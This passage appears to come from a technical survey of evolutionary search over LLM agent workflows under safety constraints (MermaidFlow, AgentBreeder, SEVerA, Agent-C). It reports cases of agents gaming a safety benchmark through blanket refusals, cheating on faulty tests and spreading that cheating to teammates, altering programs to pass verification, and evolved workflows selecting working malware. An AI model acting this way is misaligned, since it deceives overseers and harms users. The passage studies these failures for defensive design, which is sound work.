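The search inserts the new Reviewer before deleting the old one, so every path to the Executor always contains a Reviewer. The looser rule does not reduce safety here, because limiting the design to one Reviewer did not make it safer. If the specification had fixed the number of Reviewers but not of Planners, the search could have deleted the Planner and reinserted it after the Reviewer. But the intermediate design, with no Planner, would probably score badly, so selection might remove it before the second edit.

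Kim and colleagues ran a numerical version of this test. They used a function with four peaks and classed all low values as unsafe, which divided the safe region into islands. When every starting point lay on an isolated island away from the highest peak, none of the six algorithms left that island within 100 trials in any of 20 runs. One of the six ignored the safety limit, so the limit can't be the only cause. The search also favoured high values over low ones, and the mutations were small. When the starting points covered two islands, the evolutionary algorithms could find the highest peak on a third island, but some of their trials were unsafe.

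A search over agents can use this result by starting from several kinds of seed, such as some with the Reviewer before the Planner and others with it after. A larger mutation that moves a node in one step would also work, as would having a language model rewrite the whole workflow, if it proposes the move.

Another remedy is to keep two populations. Compliant designs compete on fitness in one, and non-compliant designs compete in the other only on how small their violation is. Offspring from either population join the one they qualify for. In the stranded example, a design with two Reviewers would stay in the second population until a mutation deleted one of them, and the result would move to the first if it complied. The search never has to run a non-compliant agent. Coello Coello describes two related methods. GENOCOP III keeps one population of fully valid reference points and another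 of search points, which it repairs to evaluate them. The segregated genetic algorithm ranks its solutions once with a heavy penalty and once with a moderate one, and takes parents from the top of both lists.

### When every attempt fails

When *MermaidFlow* retries after a failed check, it gives the language model the faulty graph and the error messages, so the retry is a kind of repair. Without this feedback, a model at temperature zero would probably return the same faulty graph each time.

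More than 90% of *MermaidFlow*'s outputs become valid Python code, compared with about 50% for AFlow. If attempts were independent, MermaidFlow would need about 1.1 attempts per valid design and AFlow about 2. The difference comes from the whole system, including the diagram language, so it doesn't measure the effect of the retries alone.

The order of the steps wastes some good offspring. In each round the language model writes four candidates and a judging model picks one. The checker examines only that pick, at least in the printed algorithm. If the pick fails, the program discards all four. Suppose each candidate passes with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and the judge's pick is no more likely to pass than the rest. The pick then passes half the time, but at least one of the four passes 94% of the time. Checking all four before the judge chooses would take very little extra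 work.

The larger problem is that the printed algorithm returns the last graph even if every attempt failed. The main program then translates that graph into Python, tests it and adds it to the history from which it draws later parents. With three independent attempts per round, the chance that all three fail in at least one of 20 rounds is about 2% if each attempt has a 90% chance of passing, and 93% if each has a 50% chance. Returning the parent instead would keep the failed graph out of the history.

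Other systems handle failure differently. *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (2026) replaces an unusable proposal from the language model with a random mutation of an existing workflow, so the search never stalls. It also enforces three conditions before testing a workflow, including a path from every entry to every exit, and checks for cycles before inserting an edge. *LCO* (2026), which evolves an agent's candidate answers rather than its design, stops if every candidate violates the safety constraints. *EvoFlux* keeps a workflow that fails its checks, scores it zero and stores the specific error, such as a missing tool, to guide later edits. GRAFT, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, discards offspring that fail.

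| System | If the offspring still fails |
|---|---|
| *MermaidFlow* | uses the last attempt anyway |
| *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* | substitutes a random mutation of a parent |
| *LCO* | stops |
| *EvoFlux* | keeps it with a score of zero and the error message |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues | discards it |

For a safety constraint, any of the last four could be acceptable, provided the substitute in the second row also passes the checker.

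### Safety as a second score

AgentBreeder, by Rosser and Foerster, has no safety constraint to enforce. It treats safety as a second objective alongside capability. The search starts from seven hand-written designs and repeats these steps:

1. Run each new design on a capability test and a safety test.
2. Turn the name and code of each design into a list of 12 numbers, and use these to group similar designs into clusters.
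3. Find the Pareto front of each cluster, which consists of the designs that no other design beats on one score without being worse on the other.
4. Pick one or two designs at random from the fronts. A language model mutates a single design or combines a pair, with mutation twice as likely.
5. Add the ten offspring to the population, which never loses a member.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the designs, with up to three rounds of debugging if the code fails, and GPT-4o mini runs them. The safety test consists of harmful requests that various attack methods have made harder to refuse. Another model judges each answer against yes-or-no questions that Rosser and Foerster derived from Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

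They ran the search three times for 20 generations, each time with a different capability test: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (general knowledge) or GPQA (graduate-level science). They also measured helpfulness on TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer wrongly. The table shows how the design they chose from each run scored on held-out questions. The safest seed scored 40.8 on safety, and the seeds scored between 85.2 and 87.2 on helpfulness.

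| Capability test | Best seed's capability | Chosen design's capability | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 83.6 |
| MMLU | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 76.0 |
| GPQA | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2 | 86.8 |

Rosser and Foerster report an average safety gain of 79.4% relative to the safest seed; the average absolute gain is 32.4 percentage points. They also state that capability stayed the same or improved, but on DROP the chosen design scored 16 points below the best seed and about level with the worst.

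The safest design came from the GPQA run and scored 95.2% on safety, but only 49.6% on TruthfulQA. Rosser and Foerster found that some designs had gamed the safety test by answering "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to any question outside their domain, and they excluded these designs when choosing the best. One mutation instruction suggests a fail-safe that returns a default output when it detects harm, which may have made this shortcut easier to find. The search didn't score helpfulness, so selection didn't penalise designs that refused too much.

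When Rosser and Foerster rewarded unsafe answers instead, the search found designs that were less safe than the seeds but about as capable. When they ignored safety, they saw no strong trend in either direction. A search for capability alone therefore doesn't always make agents less safe. But this test measures how agents answer harmful requests, and the result may not hold for a Reviewer that takes time and lowers scores on ordinary tasks.

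In the DROP run, one design scored 79.0 on capability and 46.4 on safety, and another scored 62.0 on capability and 86.0 on safety. Neither beats the other on both scores, so if they were in the same cluster, both could be on its Pareto front and become parents. A constraint requiring a safety score of at least 80% would exclude the first design.

### Choosing a treatment for a safety constraint

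Rejecting offspring before any test run works well for structural constraints such as "every path to the Executor passes through a Reviewer". The check takes little compute, no non-compliant agent runs, and the constraint holds no matter how much breaking it would raise fitness. When an offspring fails the check, the program should give the error message to the language model so it can try again, and keep the parent if the last attempt fails. If the search gets stuck, the engineers can add larger mutations, more varied seeds or a second population of designs that are never run.

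Repair suits constraints with one standard fix, such as inserting a tested Reviewer with a locked prompt. The program should write the repair back to the offspring and run the checker again. Repair is a poor choice when a good fix takes judgement, because the language model can then produce a Reviewer that does nothing.

Engineers can only check a limit on the agent's failure rate by running designs that may violate it, so the tests need simulated tools and an isolated environment. A search that scores capability and safety separately helps show how much capability is lost at a given level of safety. AgentBreeder's three runs cost about $600 in total, or roughly a dollar per design, so such a search need not be expensive when the tests involve only questions and answers. The engineers can then reject every design below the required safety level, along with any that reaches it by refusing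 ordinary requests.

Penalties and stochastic ranking suit preferences that can be violated without harming anyone. EvoMAS, for example, makes a small deduction for the tokens and time a design uses. A design that uses more of both can still be worth keeping if it solves enough extra tasks.

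## Proving the constraint for each new design

Constraint-preserving operators limit the edits that a search can make. Alternatively, the search can allow any edit and admit only the offspring that a verifier can prove compliant. This is rejection with a stronger checker than the dominance check, which examines only the graph. A program verifier analyzes the code and can prove that a contract, such as "the Executor receives only commands on the approved list", holds for every input.

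### Proof as a fitness score

Researchers combined verifiers with evolution long before language models could write programs. They often used a model checker, which explores every state a finite system can reach to determine whether a rule about its behaviour always holds. Johnson, in *Genetic Programming with Fitness based on Model Checking*, evolved a vending machine controller this way. The search used a list of temporal rules, with no example runs, and scored each controller by the number of rules it satisfied. Tsarev and Egorov (2011) classify the method as a (1+λ) evolution strategy, in which one parent produces λ mutants per round and the best of the parent and its mutants becomes the next parent.

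A proof result is a coarse guide for such a search. Suppose a correct program needs ten yes-or-no choices to be right. If a correct program scores 1 and every other program scores 0, the search can only guess, and random guessing takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. Now suppose the score counts the right choices. A search that starts with five wrong, flips one choice at random and keeps only improvements needs an average of

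10/5 + 10/4 + 10/3 + 10/2 + 10/1 ≈ 23

attempts. Counting satisfied rules falls between these extremes. *Automated Model Design Using Genetic Algorithms and Model Checking* (2009) found that this count has plateaux, where many different candidates share a score and the search gets no direction. Its own fitness functions also used the model checker's counterexamples, and the genetic algorithm succeeded more often.

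Katz and Peled (2014), in *Synthesis of Parametric Programs using Genetic Programming and Model Checking*, made the verdict on each rule finer. Their model checker distinguishes four levels:

1. No execution satisfies the rule.
2. Some executions satisfy it and others don't.
3. An execution can violate it only by passing up, infinitely often, a choice that would have led to satisfying it.
4. Every execution satisfies it.

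They applied this to mutual exclusion, the classic problem of ensuring that two processes sharing a resource never use it at the same time. This requirement is a safety property, while the requirement that a process that wants the resource eventually gets it is a liveness property. The search writes the code that each process runs before and after using the resource. A program gets no credit for liveness if it violates safety, and a small penalty for length discourages useless code.

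Each run started with 150 random programs and lasted up to 2,000 rounds, with 150 mutants per round and no crossover. Many runs first settled on programs that avoided deadlock but could leave one process waiting forever. In one such run, a mutation added a line that slightly lowered the score because of the length penalty. A later mutation changed a loop condition and produced a fully correct program similar to Dekker's algorithm, a well-known solution from the 1960s. Katz and Peled also found solutions that are arguably simpler than the standard one by Peterson. They report no success rate and note that a run may end without a correct program.

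For short programs without loops, they replaced the model checker with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. One task was to average two whole numbers X and Y, rounding down, without the overflow that X + Y can cause. The first candidate added the numbers and halved the sum, and the solver returned a counterexample with large inputs. The second halved each number before adding, which fails when both are odd. The third was

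(X and Y) + ((X xor Y) >> 1),

where "and" and "xor" work bit by bit and ">> 1" halves the result. The solver proved this correct for all inputs of the given width. The search kept each counterexample as a test for later candidates. This made the score finer, and running a test is faster than calling the solver. Krawiec, Błądek and Swan developed the same idea in 2017 under the name counterexample-driven genetic programming.

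These searches needed a graded score because their only goal was to satisfy the specification, and they started from programs that didn't. They could also evaluate up to 300,000 candidates per run. A search over agent designs can evaluate only tens, but it can start from compliant seeds and use the task score as a guide, so the verifier only has to return pass or fail.

### The constrained problem in SEVerA

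SEVerA, the system by Banerjee and colleagues that section two introduced for its contracts, searches for agents in this way. Leaving out the reference answers, its problem is

maximise (1/|D|) · Σ R(x, f(x)) over the examples x in D

subject to Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x)) for all x,

where f is the agent program, D is a small training set and R is the reward, which plays the part of fitness.

The programs are in a subset of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each function requires and ensures, and the verifier tries to prove it. SEVerA forbids direct model calls. Every call goes through a wrapper with its own precondition Φₗ and postcondition Ψₗ. The wrapper works as follows:

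1. A prompting program builds the prompt from the inputs.
2. The model answers, and a short program extracts the relevant part, y.
3. A checker evaluates Ψₗ on the inputs and y. If Ψₗ holds, the wrapper returns y.
4. Otherwise, the wrapper adds the conditions that failed to the next prompt and tries again, up to five times in all.
5. If every attempt fails, the wrapper returns the output of a fallback, an ordinary program that the verifier has already proved to satisfy the contract.

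The proof that the wrapper satisfies its contract has two cases. If it returns y from step 3, the checker has just confirmed Ψₗ. If it returns the fallback's output, the earlier proof applies. Neither case mentions the model's parameters θ, so for all θ and x,

Φₗ(x) ⇒ Ψₗ(x, wrapper_θ(x)).

Fine-tuning the model, replacing it or rewriting its prompt can't break the contract.

In the running example, the Reviewer's contract could again limit its output to REJECT or a plan made up of allowed commands, with REJECT as the fallback. If a mutation tells the Reviewer to approve any plan that looks complete, still only allowed commands can get through. But the contract doesn't protect the Reviewer's judgement about whether those commands are a good idea.

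### Four stages and a pool

A language model called the planner writes the candidates. Each round has four stages:

1. **Ideation.** The planner proposes wrapped model calls, each with a contract, a prompting program and a fallback. The verifier checks the fallbacks.
2. **Search.** The planner writes an agent program that uses these calls.
3. **Verification.** Dafny tries to prove the specification from the contracts. If it fails, the planner gets the error and tries again.
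4. **Learning.** If the underlying model's parameters are accessible, the system fine-tunes them for higher reward and for outputs that meet the contracts more often. The proof holds for all parameters, so this training needs no constraint.

Verified agents enter a pool. The system runs the best one on D and gives that agent's failures to the planner as feedback for the next candidate. When a fixed budget runs out, the system returns the agent with the highest reward, or nothing if no candidate passed verification.

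One of Banerjee and colleagues' examples shows how a proof can cover all parameter values. The task is to recover the formula √(1.23x) from noisy data, with the constraint that the output must be at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1 and at least √x for x above 1. The first candidate was ax + b, where small neural networks set a and b between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected it because a = b = 0 gives zero everywhere. The second was a·x^d, with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. When x is below 1, lowering the exponent raises the value, so x^d ≥ x^0.8. When x is above 1, raising the exponent raises the value, so x^d ≥ √x. Multiplying by a, which is at least 1, preserves both inequalities. Every permitted pair of a and d therefore satisfies the constraint, so training could search the whole range. It produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, close to the true values of 1.109 and 0.5.

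### What the soundness theorem assumes

The main theorem states that if SEVerA returns an agent f*, then

A ⇒ for all x: Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f*(x)),

where A is a set of axioms that the user supplies about the library functions. The proof is short: every agent in the pool passed verification, the contracts hold for all parameters, and f* comes from the pool.

The guarantee depends on A. The user has to describe the library functions correctly, and the functions must always terminate and have no side effects. SEVerA doesn't verify any of this. It also relies on Dafny's verifier and the tool that translates the finished agent into Python.

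The customer-service agents' fallback is to transfer the customer to a human. The proof that this is allowed relies on an axiom that such a transfer complies with the policy regardless of what happened earlier. If a company forbade transfers before the customer had logged in, the axiom would be false, but Dafny would still accept the fallback. Contradictory axioms are worse, because any contract can be proved from them. Such errors let Dafny accept designs that violate the constraint, and a search that tries many candidates is likely to find some of these designs.

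The ban on side effects matters for agents with real tools because a program could delete a file halfway through, return a harmless message, and still satisfy a contract on its output. In the customer-service tasks, each program returns a list of proposed tool calls, and the system checks them before anything runs. The guarantee covers actions only if the agent is built this way.

### Results

Banerjee and colleagues tested SEVerA on four benchmarks. On HumanEvalDafny and DafnyBench, the agent adds the hints that Dafny needs to verify a given program, and the constraint forbids changing the program. On GSM-Symbolic, it turns school mathematics problems into formulas, which must have valid syntax. On τ²-bench, it serves shop or airline customers under a company policy. The underlying model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the Dafny tasks and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the other two benchmarks.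 The table gives the share of held-out tasks solved. In the first two rows, a changed program counts as a failure.

| Task set | Best earlier method | Same search without constraints | SEVerA | Answers from the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | 86.9% | 84.8% | 97.0% | 5.1% |
| DafnyBench | 81.6% | 79.2% | 89.1% | 7.9% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 44.7% | – | 66.0% | 2.1% |
| τ²-bench, shop | 42.2% | 49.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% |
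| τ²-bench, airline | 39.4% | 44.7% | 52.6% | 21.6% |

SEVerA's agents never violated a constraint. Without constraints, the same search produced agents that broke the airline's policy in 25.5% of conversations and changed 5.1% of the programs in HumanEvalDafny. On the fourth kind of task, recovering formulas from data as in the example above, SEVerA found a verified program for 33 of 35 problems, while PySR, a standard genetic programming tool, violated the constraints on 63% of them.

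Some of the test sets are small. The airline set has 38 conversations, so 52.6% is 20 successes and the best earlier method's 39.4% is 15. By the formula given earlier for tests without failures, zero violations in 38 trials would by itself be consistent with a true violation rate of up to 7.6%, so the reason to expect no violations on other inputs is the proof.

Part of the gain on GSM-Symbolic came from fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, SEVerA solved 53.2% of the problems, which is the fairer figure for a search that doesn't change the underlying model. Banerjee and colleagues also compare their airline result with 47.3% for an earlier system running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kamath and colleagues' paper on that system reports 43.5% on an older version of the benchmark, so neither number supports a close comparison.

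### Using the verifier with mutation and crossover

SEVerA's planner writes each candidate from the best previous program and its failures. SEVerA isn't a genetic algorithm and never combines two parents, but its verifier doesn't depend on how a candidate was produced, so mutation and crossover could supply the candidates instead.

The contracts would make this easier. A wrapped call brings its contract and its proved fallback into any design that receives it. After a crossover, the verifier only has to show that each call's precondition holds in its new place and that the contracts together imply the specification. Take the crossover child that lost its Reviewer:

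PROBLEM → Planner → Executor → RETURN

If the Executor requires a list of approved commands but the Planner's contract guarantees only text, the verifier can't prove the Executor's precondition, so it rejects the child and identifies the call that failed the check. It would also reject the parent in which the Reviewer comes before the Planner, because its Executor receives a plan that no Reviewer has checked.

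Many mutations would need little or no new proof. Changing a prompt's wording or swapping the underlying model leaves the contract intact, and most of the successful mutations in EvoMAS were of these two kinds. Edits to the wiring, a contract or a fallback would need a new proof.

However, mechanical crossover may produce few offspring that pass verification. Dafny often needs intermediate assertions to find a proof, and the program for a·x^d contains several. Swapping program parts can separate these assertions from the code they support, and Dafny then can't prove that the new design meets the constraint even when it does. A language model can write new assertions for the combined program, which a fixed swap rule can't do. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test either kind of crossover, so their results don't show how many offspring would pass.

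### What a proof leaves out

A fallback can satisfy its contract and still be useless. On GSM-Symbolic, it returns "0", which is a valid formula but was never the right answer in these tests. On the airline tasks, it hands the customer to a human. This fallback supplied the final output in more than a fifth of cases, but solved 5.4% of the tasks when used alone. The Reviewer's fallback has the same weakness, because an agent can comply fully by rejecting every plan. The search therefore has to track how often the fallback runs as well as whether the contract holds. Adding the failed conditions to the wrapper's feedback to the model reduced fallback use on HumanEvalDafny from 9.1% to 5.1% and raised the success rate from 88.8% to 97.0%.

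Many constraints don't fit the required form. A contract on a model call covers one input and one output at a time, so it can't express "the messages reveal nothing about the password", which is a property of pairs of runs. It also can't require a plan to be a good idea.

Even when a constraint is precise, it may be impossible to decide whether a program satisfies it. Katz and Peled point out that no algorithm can verify every program designed for an arbitrary number of processes. For such programs, they checked many particular cases and treated success as strong evidence of correctness. In one study, they evolved network layouts to break a published coordination protocol, found a layout that exposed an error, and then evolved a correction that passed on the layouts collected so far. This is testing because it covers only some of the possible layouts, although the model checker checks each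 of those completely.

SEVerA treats a proof that runs out of time as a failure. This is the right choice for a safety constraint because the only error it can cause is rejecting a good design. But the search then favours programs that are easy to verify, which may not be the best or the safest.

### Whether constraints help the search

Banerjee and colleagues argue that constraints can improve performance by pruning the search. Their best evidence comes from the Dafny tasks, where an agent can cheat by altering the program until it verifies. Even when such cheating counts as success, the search without constraints scores 88.9% on HumanEvalDafny, compared with 97.0% for SEVerA. When the planner couldn't cheat this way, it wrote one component to handle changes to the original program and another to handle failed proofs. Most of the gain remains even when they exclude every case in which the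 fallback ran.

On τ²-bench, however, the planner in the unconstrained search also lacked the policy specification, so some of the improvement may come from access to the specification rather than from pruning.

They also prove that a guard need not reduce reward. Wrapping any model in the full specification either leaves each output unchanged or replaces it with a compliant one, so total reward can't fall if compliant outputs always earn more than non-compliant ones. That assumption is reasonable when a violation is also a wrong answer, as with a formula that doesn't parse. It fails when breaking the constraint helps to solve tasks, as dropping the Reviewer may. The constraint then reduces reward, and no pruning argument changes that.

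### Checking actions instead of designs

Agent-C, the monitor by Kamath and colleagues, enforces constraints without proving anything about the design. If τ is the record of tool calls so far and e is the next call that the model proposes, Agent-C allows e only when

some continuation β makes τeβ satisfy the whole specification.

An SMT solver searches for such a continuation. If none exists, the call would make a violation unavoidable, so Agent-C blocks the call and prompts the model for another one. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C records an error message that has no effect on the tools.

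The check can also read the state of the tools. One shop policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. In a test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund through PayPal, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply even though its instructions included the policy. Agent-C compared the request with the order's payment record and blocked the refund. Across 17 such adversarial shop tasks, the model completed the forbidden goal in 29% of cases without Agent-C and in none with it. With Qwen3-32B, the checks increased the average task time from 333 to 480 seconds.

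Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant record stays compliant whenever Agent-C adds a call. The guarantee is weaker for rules that require a later action. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", Agent-C allows the agent to open the file because a later call could close it. If the agent stops before closing it, Agent-C can mark the run as an error but can't make the agent close the file, so the theorem about complete runs covers only those that end without such an error.

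Agent-C checks every call before it takes effect, so its guarantee doesn't depend on having encountered the input before. Banerjee and colleagues' objection that run-time methods cover only observed runs and can't guarantee safety on unseen inputs is therefore too strong. The guarantee does depend on every action passing through the monitor, and on no other process changing the tools' records between the check and the call. A proof about the design adds advance knowledge that the program will always have a compliant output to give.

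The two methods also work together. For the τ²-bench tasks, SEVerA uses the Agent-C checker as its contract and applies it to the list of calls the program proposes. The search can then improve how the agent handles customers without changing the checker.

A monitor outside the design needs no new proof for each offspring, and a mutation of the design can't remove it. Suppose the monitor allows a command only if a fixed, trusted Reviewer has approved the plan that contains it. The crossover child without a Reviewer would then have every command blocked and would solve almost nothing, so selection would favour designs that include the Reviewer. This requires the monitor to run during the fitness tests as well as after deployment. If engineers add it only at the end, the search may already have chosen a design that depends on actions the monitor blocks.

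## Whether a compliant design behaves safely

A search can admit only designs that satisfy their specification and still return an agent that does harm. Getting from compliance to safety takes an argument with four premises:

1. The seed designs comply with the specification.
2. Every variation operator preserves compliance, or a sound checker removes the offspring that violate the specification.
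3. The system that runs is the one the checker examined.
4. A compliant system behaves safely under the conditions in which people use it.

Under premise 1, the seed designs comply, and under premise 2, so does every design that later joins the population. By induction, every design in every generation complies. *MermaidFlow*'s lemma supports an induction of this kind. But neither premise covers what an agent does, so the induction can't establish anything about behaviour.

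If the specification were instead "every node's name starts with a capital letter", operators could easily preserve it, and every design would still satisfy it after a thousand generations, but nobody would think the designs were any safer. The Reviewer constraint seems more valuable only because people believe that an agent does less harm when a Reviewer comes before the Executor. That belief is premise 4, and it applies to the running agent only if premise 3 is also true.

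### From the checked graph to the running code

*MermaidFlow* checks a graph that is never run directly. Once the graph passes, GPT-4o-mini translates it into Python, and the search tests the Python. No check compares the Python with the graph. *MermaidFlow* describes the translation as straightforward and reliable, but in its published example for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the Python differs from the graph in several ways.

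In that workflow, three nodes write solutions, an ensemble node picks one, and a test node tries it. The differences are in what happens when the test fails.

| After a failed test | Graph | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | a code-writing node | a general model call |
| Its input | the output of the test node | only the original problem |
| What follows | the result goes to RETURN | a second test, then the new solution if it passes and the old one if it doesn't |

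The prompt for this step tells the model that the previous solution failed and asks for a better one, but the code never passes that solution on. The second test is probably an improvement. None of this is dangerous in a workflow that solves programming exercises, but the same kinds of difference could disable a Reviewer. Suppose the translation of the running example contained these lines:

plan = planner(problem)
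verdict = reviewer(plan)
executor(plan)

All three nodes run in the order the graph requires. But no line of code uses the Reviewer's verdict, so the Executor carries out plans the Reviewer has rejected.

Such a fault can also pass from parent to offspring. When GPT-4o-mini translates a new graph, its prompt includes a parent's graph and Python code as an example. The model may copy the unused verdict into the new program, and the graph checker will miss it each time because the graph itself is correct.

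A fixed translator removes most of this risk because engineers can test one program thoroughly instead of trusting a new translation for every design. The interpreter in EvoMAS works this way. Alternatively, a verifier can examine the agent's program, as in SEVerA, although the final conversion to Python still has to be correct.

### Changes after the check

A faithful translation describes the design only as it was when the checker examined it. Someone may later replace the underlying model, add a tool or widen a permission, and some agents make such changes themselves. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how safety changed in agents that update their own model, memory or tools.

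Shao and colleagues tested models that had generated their own coding problems and trained on them. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder refused 31.3% of requests to write malware before this training and 0.6% afterwards. When the researchers examined the training data, they found ordinary coding tasks and nothing explicitly harmful.

Memory can have a similar effect without any change to the model's parameters. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software-repair tasks for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. With those notes in its prompt, its refusal rate on malware requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. An instruction to treat the notes only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

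The decline can also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent stayed about as safe as it had been at the start for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and began to offer refunds to other customers who were not entitled to them.

A different problem arises when an agent writes a tool for a harmless task, because it may reuse the tool where mistakes matter. One agent wrote a function to decide whether a web address belonged to a given domain. The function only checked whether the address ended with the domain name, so when the agent later used it to screen links, it accepted malicious_example.com as part of example.com. Across eight underlying models, an average of 65.5% of such reuses were unsafe. Shao and colleagues chose the 25 test cases to expose known vulnerabilities, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

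An agent's model version, prompts, tools, permissions or memory can change while its workflow graph stays identical, and a dominance check would then give the same result. Engineers can store the first four alongside each result and repeat the checks whenever one of them changes. This is harder for memory, which may change after every task, but engineers can freeze it or monitor the agent's actions while it runs.

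### A harmless-looking edit that made an agent less safe

Even if the running system is identical to the one that was checked, it can comply with the constraints and still be unsafe. An experiment by Shao and colleagues with AFlow shows how a workflow that looks harmless can behave badly.

Shao and colleagues started from a design with a single step, an answer generator running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. AFlow improved the design over 20 iterations, using problems from HumanEval. The researchers then gave the original design and the best-scoring workflow the 160 requests for malicious programs in the RedCode-Gen benchmark, which covers eight kinds, including viruses and ransomware. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 for a refusal to 10 for fully working malware.

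| Design | Requests refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original single step | 36.3% | 54.4% |
| After AFlow | 5.6% | 83.1% |
| After AFlow, with a safety instruction in the ensemble node | 13.1% | 77.5% |

The search raised accuracy on the HumanEval validation problems from 81.6% to 93.3%, as its designers intended, but the number of malware requests the agent refused fell from 58 to 9.

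The evolved workflow generates three answers independently, and an ensemble node selects one. It would pass *MermaidFlow*'s five checks, whose only requirement for an ensemble node is that it have at least two inputs. *MermaidFlow*'s workflow for HumanEval also begins with three code-writing nodes and an ensemble, and its instructions to the designing model recommend ensembles for programming tasks.

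Shao and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the ensemble node. In their example, the request was for a program that joins a network of hijacked computers, receives orders from a control server and sends spam. Two of the three answers only printed messages claiming to have contacted the server. The third opened a real connection, waited for orders and then sent the emails. The ensemble node chose the third because it was more detailed and followed the description more closely, which would have been a good reason on an ordinary programming problem.

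A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and that the ensemble node prefers any code to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048.

This is close to the observed 5.6%, but the match may be a coincidence. The model ran at a low temperature, so its three answers to the same request would probably have been alike. Now suppose instead that the ensemble node refuses whenever at least one attempt does. The refusal rate becomes

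1 − (1 − 0.363)³ ≈ 0.74.

The same graph can therefore be much less safe or much safer than the original design, depending on one node's selection rule. The cautious rule would also reject more harmless requests, and using it in a program would require a reliable way to recognise refusals.

To fix this, Shao and colleagues told the ensemble node to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions. Refusals rose from 9 to 21 of the 160 requests, still far below the original 58. Successful attacks fell by only 5.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample this size. Shao and colleagues also point out that someone had to find the dangerous node first. Before the search, nobody knows which nodes the final workflow will contain, so the alternative is to put a safety instruction in every node that might appear.

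The experiment covers one search with one underlying model. Because it compares whole workflows, it doesn't establish how much of the decline came from the ensemble node. The original design was also far from safe. Rosser and Foerster saw no strong trend in safety when their search ignored it, so a decline like this isn't inevitable. No safety constraint failed, because the search had none. But the result does show that a well-formed edit with a sensible purpose can reduce safety.

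### Tools that are safe separately

An offspring can also be unsafe because of a combination that no check examined. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions and tools that people install in an agent. Its policy flags anything that can both read files and send data over the network. If skill A can only read files and skill B can only send data, then

Cap(A) = {read}, Cap(B) = {send}, Cap(A ∪ B) = {read, send}.

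Two skills can each pass the rule when checked separately, but an agent with both could leak a file. Applying the same rule to all the installed skills together catches the problem. A flagged pair may still be harmless, because the agent might never use the two skills together. The paper therefore also examines when the underlying model attempts the dangerous calls.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) identifies what makes such failures possible. Let cl(X) be everything an agent can reach if it starts with the capabilities in X. If each rule has the form "a leads to c", then

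cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B),

and two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately can't reach it together. The equation fails as soon as one rule needs two capabilities at once. Suppose that a username and a password together give access to an account. An agent with only the username can't log in, and neither can one with only the password, but together they can. The smallest case needs three capabilities and one such rule.

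In a workflow graph, pieces of text that are harmless separately can become unsafe together where two branches meet. For example, a node might receive a username from one branch and the password from the other. A check that follows one path at a time would find only harmless text on each.

The paper concludes that validating components separately gives no formal guarantee about the system, even if each component is carefully designed. This is a reason to check the whole offspring after every edit. If the rules for how capabilities combine are known, a program can start with all the capabilities in the design and apply the rules until no new capabilities appear. Writing down every dangerous combination is harder.

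The number of combinations grows quickly. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) counts every order in which an agent could use some or all of a skill's capabilities. A skill with three capabilities has

3 + 6 + 6 = 15

such sequences. Two skills with three different capabilities each have 30 between them when examined separately, but 1,956 when combined. The other 1,926 sequences use capabilities from both skills, so testing each skill alone can't reveal what they do. Most are probably harmless. *Runaway Reaction* proves that the implication runs only one way: if the combination is safe then each skill is safe, but safe skills needn't make a safe combination.

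Better tests of the individual parts cannot fully solve this. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a short proof that no list of approved agents can allow every safe combination and exclude every unsafe one. In a simplified version, agents α₁ and β₁ hold two halves of one dangerous program, and α₂ and β₂ hold two halves of another. Mismatched halves do nothing, so the pairs (α₁, β₂) and (α₂, β₁) are safe. A list that allows both pairs must include all four agents, so it also allows (α₁, β₁), which is unsafe.

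A stricter list could prevent both dangerous pairs by excluding β₁ and β₂, but it would also forbid the harmless pairs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* notes that a monitor with access to every agent's context would reduce the problem to the single-agent case, but that in practice the agents may belong to different parties. Divided ownership matters less in a search over designs, where one team usually controls every node, but it becomes an obstacle again when an evolved design starts to call agents that other companies run.

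### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Combinations of agents can be dangerous even without complementary tools, because agents can behave worse as a result of what they see other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test, and the instructions forbade them from writing code to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test or report the fault.

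Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions. Once the record included a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The underlying model's parameters were the same throughout.

When tested alone, this agent would meet a specification that limits cheating to 10%, but the team would exceed that limit several times over. In a workflow graph, the shared record is an edge that carries text like any other, so a mutation could add it without breaking any constraint on types or on the path to the Executor.

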